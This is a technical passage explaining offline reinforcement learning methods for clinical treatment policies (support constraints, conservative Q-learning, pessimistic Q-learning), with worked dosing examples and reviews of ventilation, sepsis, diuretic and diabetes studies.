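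The counts offer less protection than they seem to. With about 52 children in each training set, a cluster holds about 42 hours on average, and five records of an action could all come from one child in one day. Each control has its own policy, so the program never checks whether clinicians have made a particular combination of changes. "Raise" also covers any increase above a minimum size, so a small recorded increase counts as support for a large one.

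The method ran ten rounds after its initial fit, so its values cover only about the next 11 hours, while an injury may show up much later. The guarantee for SPIBB is not reassuring at this scale either. With 100 clusters, three actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, limiting the first term of the bound to a tenth of the largest total reward would require about 2.5 billion records of each supported action.

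This is a workshop paper on a small group of patients. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues acknowledge possible unmeasured confounding and say that clinicians should not use the policy until researchers have validated it at other centres and tested it prospectively.

### Diuretics for breathless patients

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used far more data and addressed a much simpler decision. The data covered 36,570 hospital stays of adults who needed extra oxygen within a day of admission. Each day, for up to eight days, the policy chose whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. The only reward came at the end of the stay or the eight days, and was 100 if the patient was discharged alive and −100 if they died.

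They reduced 243 features to 60 states and combined a batch constraint with a pessimistic model of how patients move between states, which discourages the policy from entering areas of high uncertainty. As a further safeguard, the policy left the decision to the clinician when the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome.

The finished policy deferred to clinicians in 36 states and recommended their usual choice in 22. In the other two states, it always recommended the diuretic, which clinicians had given only 34 and 35 percent of the time. Both recommendations departed from usual practice, but the test data alone contained over a thousand precedents for them.

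On 6,805 later stays, the estimated death rate fell from 6.2 to 5.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for the decrease ran from just below zero to about 1 percentage point. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two unusual states, the estimated rate fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent, with an interval for the decrease of 0.4 to 2.8 points. These estimates come from reweighting past patients, and nobody has treated patients according to the policy. Patients in the two states tended to have mild kidney impairment, which may be why clinicians held back. If clinicians were responding to something the 60 states leave out, confounding could account for part of the estimated benefit.

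When Lee and colleagues removed the rule that defers to clinicians, they found no policy that they could evaluate reliably from the records. They did not test removing the batch constraint, so the study doesn't show how much it contributed. The constraint may have had few unseen actions to exclude, because there were only two actions and both were common.

The study also gives a reference point for the ECMO results. Clinicians differed from their own estimated average policy in 22.9 percent of decisions, slightly more often than from the learned policy (21.2 percent). Some disagreement is normal even among clinicians in the same hospital.

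### Whether constraints freeze current practice

Critics can fairly say that a program limited to past treatments will never discover a better one. Suppose that dose 2 killed 5 percent of patients in shock rather than 55 percent. The best policy would then be dose 0 for low blood pressure and dose 2 in shock, which is what unconstrained fitted Q-iteration recommends when death scores −1. Under that policy, 3 percent of patients who start with low blood pressure would die, compared with 10 percent under the constrained policy.

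But nobody in the records received dose 2, so the same 220 transitions fit both cases, whether it kills 5 percent or 55 percent. A program that recommends dose 2 on this evidence will do so in both cases, and the death rate will be 3 percent in the first and 33 percent in the second. The constrained policy gives 10 percent in both. Fujimoto and colleagues note more generally that it may be impossible to learn the value of a policy that selects actions missing from the records. To find out whether dose 2 is better, the hospital needs other evidence, such as a clinical trial or records from a hospital that uses it.

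A constrained policy can still improve on current practice. In the example, it lowers the death rate from 16 to 10 percent by giving every patient the better of two doses that clinicians already use. Such gains may be large where practice varies for no good reason.

The objection is stronger when the restriction excludes treatments that are rare but not unseen. A good new drug may have been given to only four patients when the hospital collects its data, and a threshold of five would exclude it however well those patients did. Also, if clinicians follow the program, they will stop giving dose 0, and later records will contain no new evidence about it. Laroche and colleagues say that it may be better to keep trying rare actions if the program will learn from several batches of data in turn. In a hospital, that would be an experiment on patients and would need the same safeguards as any other.

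### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how often chance will mislead the program. Suppose dose 2 kills 55 percent of patients in shock and the hospital has a few records of it. With five records, there is a 13 percent chance that it looks better than dose 1, compared with about 3 percent for ten. The risk of at least one such error grows with the number of comparisons. The ECMO study had 100 clusters, four controls and three actions, or 1,200 values to estimate, and taking the maximum tends to select values that were estimated too high.

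Researchers have mostly chosen thresholds by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 records because that gave the best compromise in its simulations. Liu and colleagues suggest setting $b$ to the number of records we consider enough for a reliable estimate, divided by the total number of transitions. For continuous measurements, they suggest using a percentile of the estimated density to filter out the rarest cases. They also recommend checking how often the finished policy's choices pass the filter across the recorded states. If the choices pass too rarely, the threshold is probably too strict.

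Choosing the threshold with the best estimated value on old records is risky. In the ECMO study, the FQE score was highest with no constraint, so choosing by that score would have meant dropping it. The balance score is highest at a threshold of 5, but only by 0.65 to 0.63. It gives equal weight to estimated reward and agreement with clinicians after rescaling each to its range across the policies compared, so adding one very bad policy could change the ranking. Lee and colleagues also chose their settings by estimated value, but they rejected any policy that too few past patients had followed for the estimate to be reliable.

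A threshold also depends on what the program counts as a case. If the records are hourly, ten of them may describe a single patient, so counting patients instead of hours would be a simple improvement. The threshold should also be higher for actions that could do more harm. A large dose of a drug that can stop the heart needs more precedents than a small change in oxygen that a nurse can reverse within minutes.

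## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the values of actions the records do not favour

A support constraint limits which Q-values the program may use without changing them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead keeps every action in the comparison and changes the regression so that actions clinicians seldom or never chose get lower values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced CQL in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* as an addition of about 20 lines of code to existing programs that learn Q-values with neural networks.

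### The loss, term by term

CQL adds two terms to the squared error that fitted Q-iteration minimises in each round:

$$\hat Q_N=\arg\min_{Q}\;\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of recorded transitions and $y$ is the Bellman target. The first term is the average Q-value in the recorded states when actions are drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the designer chooses. Minimising it pushes those actions' values down. The second term is the average Q-value of the actions clinicians took, and because it is subtracted, minimising the loss pushes those values up. The final, squared term is the usual Bellman error. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the first two terms, and when it is 0 the method is ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

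The two added terms lower the value of an action that is less common in the records than under $\mu$, raise the value of one that is more common, and cancel when the two frequencies are equal. The training loss therefore depends on the value of dose 2 in shock, although no patient in shock received that dose.

### What the penalty does to a table

In a table, each value can move without affecting the others. If $\bar y(s,a)$ is the average target for patients in state $s$ who received action $a$, the part of the loss that depends on $Q(s,a)$ is proportional to

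$$\alpha\bigl(\mu(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\bigr)\,Q(s,a)+\tfrac12\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\bigl(Q(s,a)-\bar y(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(\mu-\hat\pi_b)+\hat\pi_b(Q-\bar y)=0$, and therefore

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Each action's value falls by $\alpha(r - 1)$, where $r$ is the action's probability under the chosen distribution $\mu$ divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform over the three doses in shock and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

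| Dose in shock | Patients | Clinicians' probability | Ratio | Plain value | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/6 | 2 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 100 | 5/6 | 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | Falls without limit |

Dose 2 has no recorded outcomes, so no squared error counteracts the penalty, and lowering the dose's value always reduces the loss. A program has to stop training at some point or set a minimum value. Either way, the policy now recommends dose 1. It would do the same if survival were scored as +1 instead of death as −1, because the penalty lowers dose 2's value from any starting point.

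CQL also protects against a single lucky outcome. If one patient in shock had received dose 2 and survived, plain fitted Q-iteration would give the dose a value of 0 and choose it. The clinicians' probability of choosing dose 2 would be 1/121, so the ratio would be about 40.3 and the CQL value about −3.93. True values cannot fall below −1 with this reward, so the CQL value ranks the dose last but cannot be read as a chance of dying.

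The changed values carry over to earlier decisions. For low blood pressure, clinicians gave doses 0 and 1 equally often, so a uniform $\mu$ over those two doses adds no penalty. But the targets now use −0.24 as the value of shock, which makes dose 0 worth −0.144 and dose 1 worth −0.088. The policy correctly gives dose 1 in both states, but the learned values predict that 8.8 percent of patients with low blood pressure will die, when the true figure is 10 percent.

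### The form used in practice

A uniform $\mu$ spends much of its effort on actions that already have low values. Kumar and colleagues instead make $\mu$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the highest values get the most downward pressure. The loss becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Bigl[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

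The first part, the *log-sum-exp*, is a smooth version of the maximum. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the values of doses 0 and 1 in shock settle at about −0.73 and −0.27, while the value of dose 2 keeps falling, but more and more slowly. If the records included one survivor on dose 2, its value would be about −1.59 instead of −3.93, because the penalty lowers a value less strongly as that value drops.

These results require a regression that can lower the value of one dose without changing the others, which a straight line cannot do. Fitting a line to the values in shock, with the uniform penalty and $\alpha$ at 0.1, gives −0.50 at dose 0, −0.32 at dose 1 and −0.14 at dose 2, so the policy still recommends dose 2. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.25 makes the line slope downwards, and the policy then recommends dose 0, the worst of the three. No value of $\alpha$ makes it recommend dose 1. Neural networks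 are far more flexible, but they also share information between actions, so $\alpha$ may have to be larger than the value calculated with a table.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues first analyse a version that has only the push-down term. When $\alpha$ is large enough, this version keeps every Q-value in the recorded states at or below its true value. The estimates are safe but very pessimistic, because the term lowers the values of good actions along with those of bad ones.

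Adding the push-up term gives a tighter but weaker guarantee, which covers only the policy's expected value and requires $\mu$ to be the policy itself. For a state like shock, where one decision settles the outcome, it says that

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi}(s)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)+\text{sampling error}$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the true average Q-value of the actions the policy $\pi$ takes and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the estimate. The sum is zero if the policy copies the clinicians exactly and positive otherwise. Over a longer course of treatment, the reductions at later decisions add up, with discounting.

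The true value of dose 1 is −0.30, but CQL with a uniform $\mu$ estimates it at −0.24, so the method overestimates both this dose and the greedy policy that always chooses it. If $\mu$ were the greedy policy, the estimate would be −0.32, which is below the true value. However, a $\mu$ that always picks dose 1 would not penalise dose 2 until dose 2 had the highest estimated value. The log-sum-exp form is a compromise between the two. Its bound applies to a policy that picks doses in proportion to $e^{Q}$, and its estimate of −0.27 for dose 1 is still slightly too high.

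The guarantee also assumes that clinicians took every action at least occasionally in every recorded state, so it doesn't formally cover dose 2, where the formula would divide by zero. The setting $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh sampling error, although the required size shrinks with more records. The policy must also change slowly during learning. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, and Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

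CQL provably maximises the reward estimated from the records, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. With high probability, the resulting policy is worse than the clinicians' by at most a margin that shrinks with more data. This makes CQL safer than plain fitted Q-iteration, but it penalises every departure from usual practice, even those supported by good evidence.

### Results on simulated robots

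Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on standard tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With expert records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, CQL scored 109.9, barely above the 109.0 of simple imitation. With a mixture of random and expert records, CQL scored 110.5, while imitation scored 10.1 and the best of the earlier methods 11.1. Imitation copies both good and bad behaviour, whereas CQL can use the rewards to tell them apart.

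"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also compares predicted rewards with the rewards the policies earned. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were between 7 and 43 points too low, or between 23 and 157 points too low without the push-up term. The predictions of a method that constrained the policy but not the Q-values were between 4 and about 1,400 points too high.

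That constrained method leaves inflated values in place. On expert Hopper records, its highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions was above the values of the expert's actions, and the difference grew during training. The policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded actions kept the higher values and the policy did not deteriorate in this way.

### DeepVent

DeepVent, a 2022 program for setting mechanical ventilators, is a well-known medical use of CQL. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of 61,532 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided the first 72 hours of each patient's ventilation into four-hour windows and described the patient with 36 variables.

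In each window, the policy chose the volume of each breath (tidal volume), the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP) and the concentration of oxygen. Each setting had seven ranges, giving 343 possible actions. The final reward was +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. A smaller reward along the way was meant to favour improvement in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's condition is from normal. The printed formula rewards a rising score, which indicates a sicker patient, but this is presumably a mistake.

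Kondrup and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 2 and chose 0.1. They also chose a discount factor of 0.75, which is low for a policy intended to improve survival at 90 days. With this factor, a reward 17 decisions away has less than 1 percent of its original weight, so the smaller rewards along the way must have had the most influence on the early decisions.

DeepVent's baseline was double deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of double Q-learning, trained on the same data. DeepVent used the same program with the CQL terms added.

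| Setting | Usual or recommended range | DeepVent | Double deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume, per kg of ideal weight | 4–8 ml | Mostly 5–7.5 ml | Many higher choices, often above 15 ml |
| PEEP | Commonly starts at 5 cmH₂O | Mostly 0–5 cmH₂O | Spread over all levels, up to 15 cmH₂O |
| Oxygen | Clinicians often used 35–50% or above 55% | Often the same ranges | Many choices clinicians rarely made |

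Kondrup and colleagues chart the choices but do not state how often each program chose settings outside the recommended ranges. The difference in tidal volume is still medically important, because large breaths can injure the lungs. It is also the effect the penalty should have, since very large breaths were rare in the records.

On the scale from −1 to +1, fitted Q-evaluation gave clinicians 0.50, imitation 0.57, CQL with only the survival reward 0.73 and the full DeepVent 0.74. If we ignore discounting, the rise from 0.50 to 0.74 would mean 90-day deaths fell from about 25 to 13 percent. Such a large benefit from three ventilator settings is hard to believe, and fitted Q-evaluation can share the errors of the method it tests.

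Kondrup and colleagues then looked for overestimation in unusual patients. They labelled a patient *out of distribution* if at least one measurement at the start of ventilation was in the top or bottom 1 percent, which was true of about a quarter of patients. The highest possible return was 1, but double deep Q-learning's average estimate was above 1 for ordinary patients and higher still for unusual ones. DeepVent's average estimate was below 1 in both groups and differed little between them.

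An average above 1 is certainly wrong, but one below 1 may also be too high. The test is also about unusual patients, whereas CQL penalises unusual actions, and only in states that appear in the records. DeepVent's stable estimates are encouraging, but they do not show that its recommendations for unusual patients are safe. Kondrup and colleagues nevertheless expected the program to move from decision support to full automation after clinical validation.

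### Later tests in sepsis and ventilation

In *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022), Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues added CQL to an existing deep Q-learning program for fluids and vasopressors. The original program recommended low vasopressor doses even for the sickest patients, while clinicians often gave them high doses. With CQL, the recommendations moved much closer to the clinicians'. Mortality was lowest where the policy and the clinician chose the same dose, but, as in the ventilator-weaning study, this may be because those patients were easier to treat. Kaushik and colleagues did not carry out an off-policy evaluation, which they described as the necessary next step.

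In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues gave ventilation policies a more demanding test. They tested the policies on 98 *digital twins*, simulated patients whose hearts and lungs respond to the ventilator according to equations, and calibrated the simulator with data from patients in Aachen. Unlike old records, a digital twin can respond to a setting that no clinician tried.

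The policies were trained on data from 11,585 patients and chose among 13,440 combinations of five settings. Yu and colleagues checked whether each policy kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within safe limits.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation score | Met all safety limits on the digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Double deep Q-learning | Not reported | 22.5% |
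| DeepVent (standard CQL) | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| Transformer-based CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

CQL did considerably better than double deep Q-learning, so the penalty seems to have helped. But DeepVent met the limits less often than the clinicians, even though it scored much higher on old records. The support constraint did better than standard CQL.

Transformer-based CQL, the new method from Yu and colleagues, uses the patient's recent history as well as the current state, varies the strength of the penalty, and rewards lower pressure on the lungs. Because it differs from DeepVent in several ways, the comparison does not show which change helped. Its lead over the clinicians is only four simulated patients, as the percentages correspond to 47 and 43 of the 98 twins. A simulator can only reproduce the physiology its designers have included, so these results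 justify further testing but not use on a ward.

### Setting alpha without trying the policy

A hospital has to choose $\alpha$ before any patient receives the recommended treatment.

If $\alpha$ is too low, overestimated actions still have the highest values. In the example with one survivor on dose 2 and a uniform $\mu$, the policy recommends dose 2 to everyone in shock for any $\alpha$ below about 0.0075. If $\alpha$ is very high, the ratio outweighs the recorded outcomes, and the policy recommends whatever clinicians did most often.

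The right $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the reward. Kondrup and colleagues used 0.1 with a final reward of 1 point, and Kaushik and colleagues used 0.1 in their sepsis study with a final reward of 15. If Q-values were stored in a table and $\mu$ were fixed and identical in both studies, the penalty would be 15 times weaker relative to the final reward in the sepsis study. An $\alpha$ copied from another paper is therefore of little use unless the reward scales match.

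For robots with continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ automatically during training. The program raises $\alpha$ when the gap between the pushed-down values and the recorded ones exceeds a chosen limit, and lowers it when the gap is smaller. This adapts $\alpha$ to the scale of the values, but someone still has to choose the limit. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, they used constant values of $\alpha$.

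Medical studies usually try several values of $\alpha$ and score the resulting policies on records kept out of training. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues did this with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. These scores become less reliable as $\alpha$ falls and the policy moves away from the records. A hospital can reduce the risk by training policies at several values of $\alpha$ and asking clinicians to review the patients for whom the recommendations change.

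### Rare but sound treatments

The most serious criticism of CQL is that it penalises an action for being uncommon, even when there are plenty of records of it. Suppose a larger hospital has 12,000 patients in shock and gave dose 2 to 120 of them, of whom six (5 percent) died. Among the others, doses 0 and 1 were given in the same ratio as before, with the same death rates. The death rate for dose 1 is 30 percent, and 120 patients are enough to be confident that dose 2 is better.

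Clinicians choose dose 2 with a probability of 1 percent, so with a uniform $\mu$ and $\alpha$ at 0.1, CQL lowers its value from −0.05 to about −3.28, and the policy chooses dose 1. It would choose dose 2 only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.0076. But in the small hospital, the policy chooses dose 2 whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.0075, because of one lucky survivor. Almost no value of $\alpha$ gives the right answer in both hospitals, because the penalty depends on the share of patients who received the dose, not their number. A support threshold of ten patients would work in both.

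CQL can also make the opposite error and raise an action's value on little evidence. Both patients over 80 with shock and kidney failure received dose 1. If we count only these two as similar to the 84-year-old woman, the clinicians' probability of choosing dose 1 is 1, and CQL raises that dose's value by 0.067. It would raise it by the same amount if there were 2,000 such patients and all had received dose 1.

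Experiments with records of mixed quality show a related weakness. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL on a million records from each of two simulated robots, mixing expert and random behaviour. As they raised the random share from 50 to 90 percent, the policies' performance fell. Kumar and colleagues' good results with mixed data don't contradict this, because they came from comparing CQL with other methods. Some of the decline may reflect having fewer expert records, although 100,000 remained when the random share was 90 percent.

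Medical records can be much more uneven. Nambiar and colleagues studied 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the policy chose among 13 options, such as leaving treatment unchanged, raising a dose or adding a particular type of drug. Clinicians left treatment unchanged in 64 percent of visits and chose the rarest option in 0.01 percent. They made no change in about half of the visits when the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was above the target of 7 percent. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that many of these decisions reflected short consultations or a lack of specialist experience, though some may have been sensible.

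| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Intensified treatment when HbA1c was above target | Estimated total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| CQL, α = 0.5 | 64.3% | 39.9% | 3.6 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 |
| CQL, equal records of each action | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |
| Double deep Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, CQL intensified treatment about as often as the clinicians did, so it largely reproduced the habit that Nambiar and colleagues hoped to correct. It matched the clinicians' decisions 62 to 64 percent of the time, no more often than a policy of never changing treatment would. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it differed from the clinicians more often and had a higher estimated reward.

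Across three repetitions with different divisions of the data, the estimated rewards had a standard deviation of about 1 point for CQL at 0.1 and 3.5 points for the clinicians, so the difference between 5.5 and 5.7 is too small to be meaningful. More intensification is not always better, since double deep Q-learning chose it almost every time and had a negative estimated reward.

### Attempts to make the method less conservative

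Zhang and colleagues grouped similar records into clusters and sampled rare clusters more often during training. To limit the extra risk, they penalised unseen actions more strongly where the data were uncertain. They also strengthened the push-up term in the loss so that the policy could depart from the records by a set amount without penalty. In the shock example, always giving dose 1 would then have its correct value of −0.30 instead of −0.32, but this correction removes the margin that protected against sampling error. They report scores better than or similar to those of earlier methods on most of their robot tasks.

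To remedy this, Nambiar and colleagues resampled the records so that rare actions appeared more often. The most aggressive version gave every action the same number of records, which multiplied the rarest action's share by 776. CQL then hardly penalises that action, because it is now common in the resampled records. Intensification rose to 76.1 percent, as the table shows.

Resampling only copies existing patients, so it adds no evidence about the rare action. It can also undo CQL's protection. Suppose we apply the same procedure to the small hospital after one patient has survived on dose 2. Copies of her record would make up about half the records of patients in shock. With a uniform $\mu$ and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value of dose 2 would be about +0.03, and the policy would recommend it to everyone in shock. Requiring a minimum number of distinct patients for each action would prevent this,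 but we would have to count them before copying any records.

The diabetes results show some of this downside. One guideline advised against adding a sulphonylurea, a drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar, for patients over 70. Clinicians complied with it in 98.1 percent of cases and CQL with $\alpha$ at 1.0 in 98.7 percent. After the most aggressive resampling, CQL's compliance fell to 93.1 percent, the same as for double deep Q-learning. In the sepsis records that Nambiar and colleagues also studied, both resampling and a lower $\alpha$ made the policy recommend the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor more often.

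Yu and colleagues vary $\alpha$ from patient to patient, using $\alpha_0 e^{\beta u(s)}$, where $u(s)$ is the network's estimated uncertainty about the patient and $\beta$ controls how strongly that uncertainty affects $\alpha$. A designer can choose a small $\alpha_0$ for familiar patients and rely on the uncertainty to raise the penalty for others. The estimate applies to the patient, not to each action, so the penalties for a rare treatment with 120 precedents and one with a single precedent would still depend only on how common each was. Unless the program prevents it, training could also lower the loss by making $u(s)$ small, even for unfamiliar patients.

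A simpler safeguard is to rule out treatments that guidelines forbid and choose the highest-valued action among the rest. Nambiar and colleagues did this after training. For CQL with $\alpha$ at 1.0, it hardly changed the intensification rate (37.8 to 37.4 percent). For the most aggressive resampling, the rate fell from 76.1 to 68.5 percent, which suggests that some of the additional treatment broke the guidelines, although this figure varied widely between repetitions. Such rules block known dangers but cannot exclude an unseen dose that no guideline mentions.

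## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty: pessimistic Q-learning

CQL penalises a dose that a small share of patients received, even though the reliability of an estimate depends on the number of patients who received the dose. Pessimistic Q-learning estimates how wrong each Q-value could be and subtracts that amount. The program then ranks doses by the result, a lower confidence limit that the true value is unlikely to fall below.

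Many online programs instead add a bonus for uncertainty and rank actions by an upper confidence limit. This optimism suits a program that can try the action and learn from the result, which an offline program cannot do. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the penalty as the same bonus with its sign reversed.

Pessimism also produces errors, since it undervalues good treatments along with bad ones. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why these errors usually do less harm than overvaluing does. One badly overvalued policy is enough to cause harm, because the program will choose it. Undervaluing does comparable harm only if it affects every good policy.

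### A penalty based on counts

Suppose we subtract $1/\sqrt n$ from each value in the small hospital example, where $n$ is the number of patients who received the dose in that state. The standard error of a death rate is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, so this penalty is at least two standard errors. We don't let any value fall below −1, the value of certain death, and we give that value to any dose with no records.

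| State | Dose | Patients | Estimate | Penalty | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | 20 | −0.60 | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Shock | 1 | 100 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Shock | 2 | 0 | None | None | −1 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | 50 | −0.24 | 0.14 | −0.38 |
| Low blood pressure | 1 | 50 | −0.12 | 0.14 | −0.26 |

The estimates for low blood pressure use −0.40 as the value of shock, so the penalty also lowers the estimates for the earlier decision. The policy gives dose 1 in both states, and 10 percent of patients who start with low blood pressure die. The estimated value of −0.26 corresponds to a death rate of 26 percent, which is higher than the actual rate because the estimate is a cautious limit.

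If one patient in shock had received dose 2 and survived, the estimate would be 0 and the penalty 1, so the dose would still have a value of −1. Dose 2 would rank ahead of dose 1 only after seven survivors in a row. If the dose kills 55 percent of patients, seven in a row would survive only about 0.4 percent of the time. The drawback is that even a dose that saved everyone would need seven patients to rank ahead of dose 1.

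The same penalty gives the right answer in the larger hospital, where 120 of 12,000 patients in shock received dose 2 and 5 percent of those 120 died. The lower limit there is −0.14 for dose 2 and −0.31 for dose 1, so the policy chooses dose 2. Almost no setting of CQL led to the right choice in both hospitals.

For the 84-year-old woman with kidney failure, the data contain only two similar patients, both given dose 1. If both survived, dose 1 has a lower limit of −0.71. If either died, all three doses have a lower limit of −1 and the program cannot rank them. It should then leave the decision to the clinician instead of taking the first dose on its list. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval for a policy's value and not using the policy until more data are available.

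### Pessimistic value iteration and Q-learning

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts from the last of $H$ decisions and works backwards. At decision $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \min\bigl\{\hat y_h(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a),\ H-h+1\bigr\}\Bigr\}$$

Here $\hat y_h(s,a)$ is the estimated average Bellman target and $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is the penalty. The outer limits keep the value within its possible range, since each reward in this setting lies between 0 and 1.

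Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the update rule of ordinary Q-learning:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a)+\eta_n\bigl\{r+V_{h+1}(s')-b_n\bigr\},\qquad b_n=c_b\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the action has appeared so far in that state at that decision, and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the current value of the next state. The step size $\eta_n=(H+1)/(H+n)$ falls as $n$ grows. The constant $c_b$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\iota$ grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and the confidence required. Every entry in the program's table starts at 0, and the program reads each record once.

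Both algorithms treat 0 as the lowest possible value, so a designer who scores death as −1 has to lower that minimum, as with Liu and colleagues' filter.

The penalties in the proofs are also far larger than $1/\sqrt n$. With two decisions, 220 transitions, 95 percent confidence and $c_b=1$, the formula gives $b_n$ of about 2.9 after 100 patients have received dose 1 in shock. Values in the example span a range of 1, so every dose would be at the floor. Even multiplying the example's penalties by six would put both doses for low blood pressure at −1. Designers therefore have to choose a smaller scale, which is much the same problem as choosing $\alpha$ in CQL.

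A penalty can be smaller if it takes account of how much outcomes vary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties that use only the count as overly pessimistic, because they assume the largest possible variation. In the larger hospital, two standard errors for dose 2 come to 0.04, less than half the count-based penalty of 0.09. But a single survivor shows no variation, so a penalty based only on observed variation would be zero where we need it most. Shi and colleagues' second, more efficient algorithm uses the variation but also includes terms that depend only on the count.

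### Covering one good policy

Plain fitted Q-iteration needs informative records about every policy it might choose, whereas a pessimistic method needs them only for one good policy. Buckman and colleagues' bound shows the difference:

$$v^{*}-v^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\bigl\{v^{*}-v^{\pi}+(1+\kappa)\,\mu^{\pi}\bigr\}+(1-\kappa)\max_{\pi}\mu^{\pi}$$

The left side is again the reward that patients lose compared with the best policy. The term $\mu^\pi$ is a high-probability bound on the error in the estimated value of policy $\pi$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, the last term is the uncertainty about the least understood policy, even if that policy is absurd. The full penalty removes this term, and what remains is small if at least one good policy has a well-estimated value.

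Buckman and colleagues argue that the difference matters in most real problems. Policies far outnumber records, so many policies have uncertain values, and most policies are bad. A program that picks the policy with the highest estimated value will therefore probably pick a bad one that it has overvalued.

They also analyse methods that penalise a policy for departing from past behaviour. These methods treat every departure as equally uncertain, and they may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. CQL has a similar weakness, as seen at the larger hospital.

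Jin and colleagues' guarantee shows which records count. If the penalties are at least as large as the errors in the estimated targets everywhere, then

$$v^{*}-v^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr]$$

The average covers only the states and actions that patients would encounter under the best policy $\pi^*$. In the small example, that policy gives dose 1 in both states, and 20 percent of patients with low blood pressure go into shock. The bound is $2\times(0.14+0.2\times0.10)$, or about 0.32, while the actual loss is zero. The bound does not depend on dose 2, so the missing records do not weaken the guarantee.

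If dose 2 killed only 5 percent of patients, the best policy would use it, and its penalty of 1 would be included in the sum. The bound would then be about 1.5, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. A pessimistic method protects patients from a bad unseen treatment but cannot find a good one. Jin and colleagues prove that this remaining uncertainty is unavoidable, in the sense that no method can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem.

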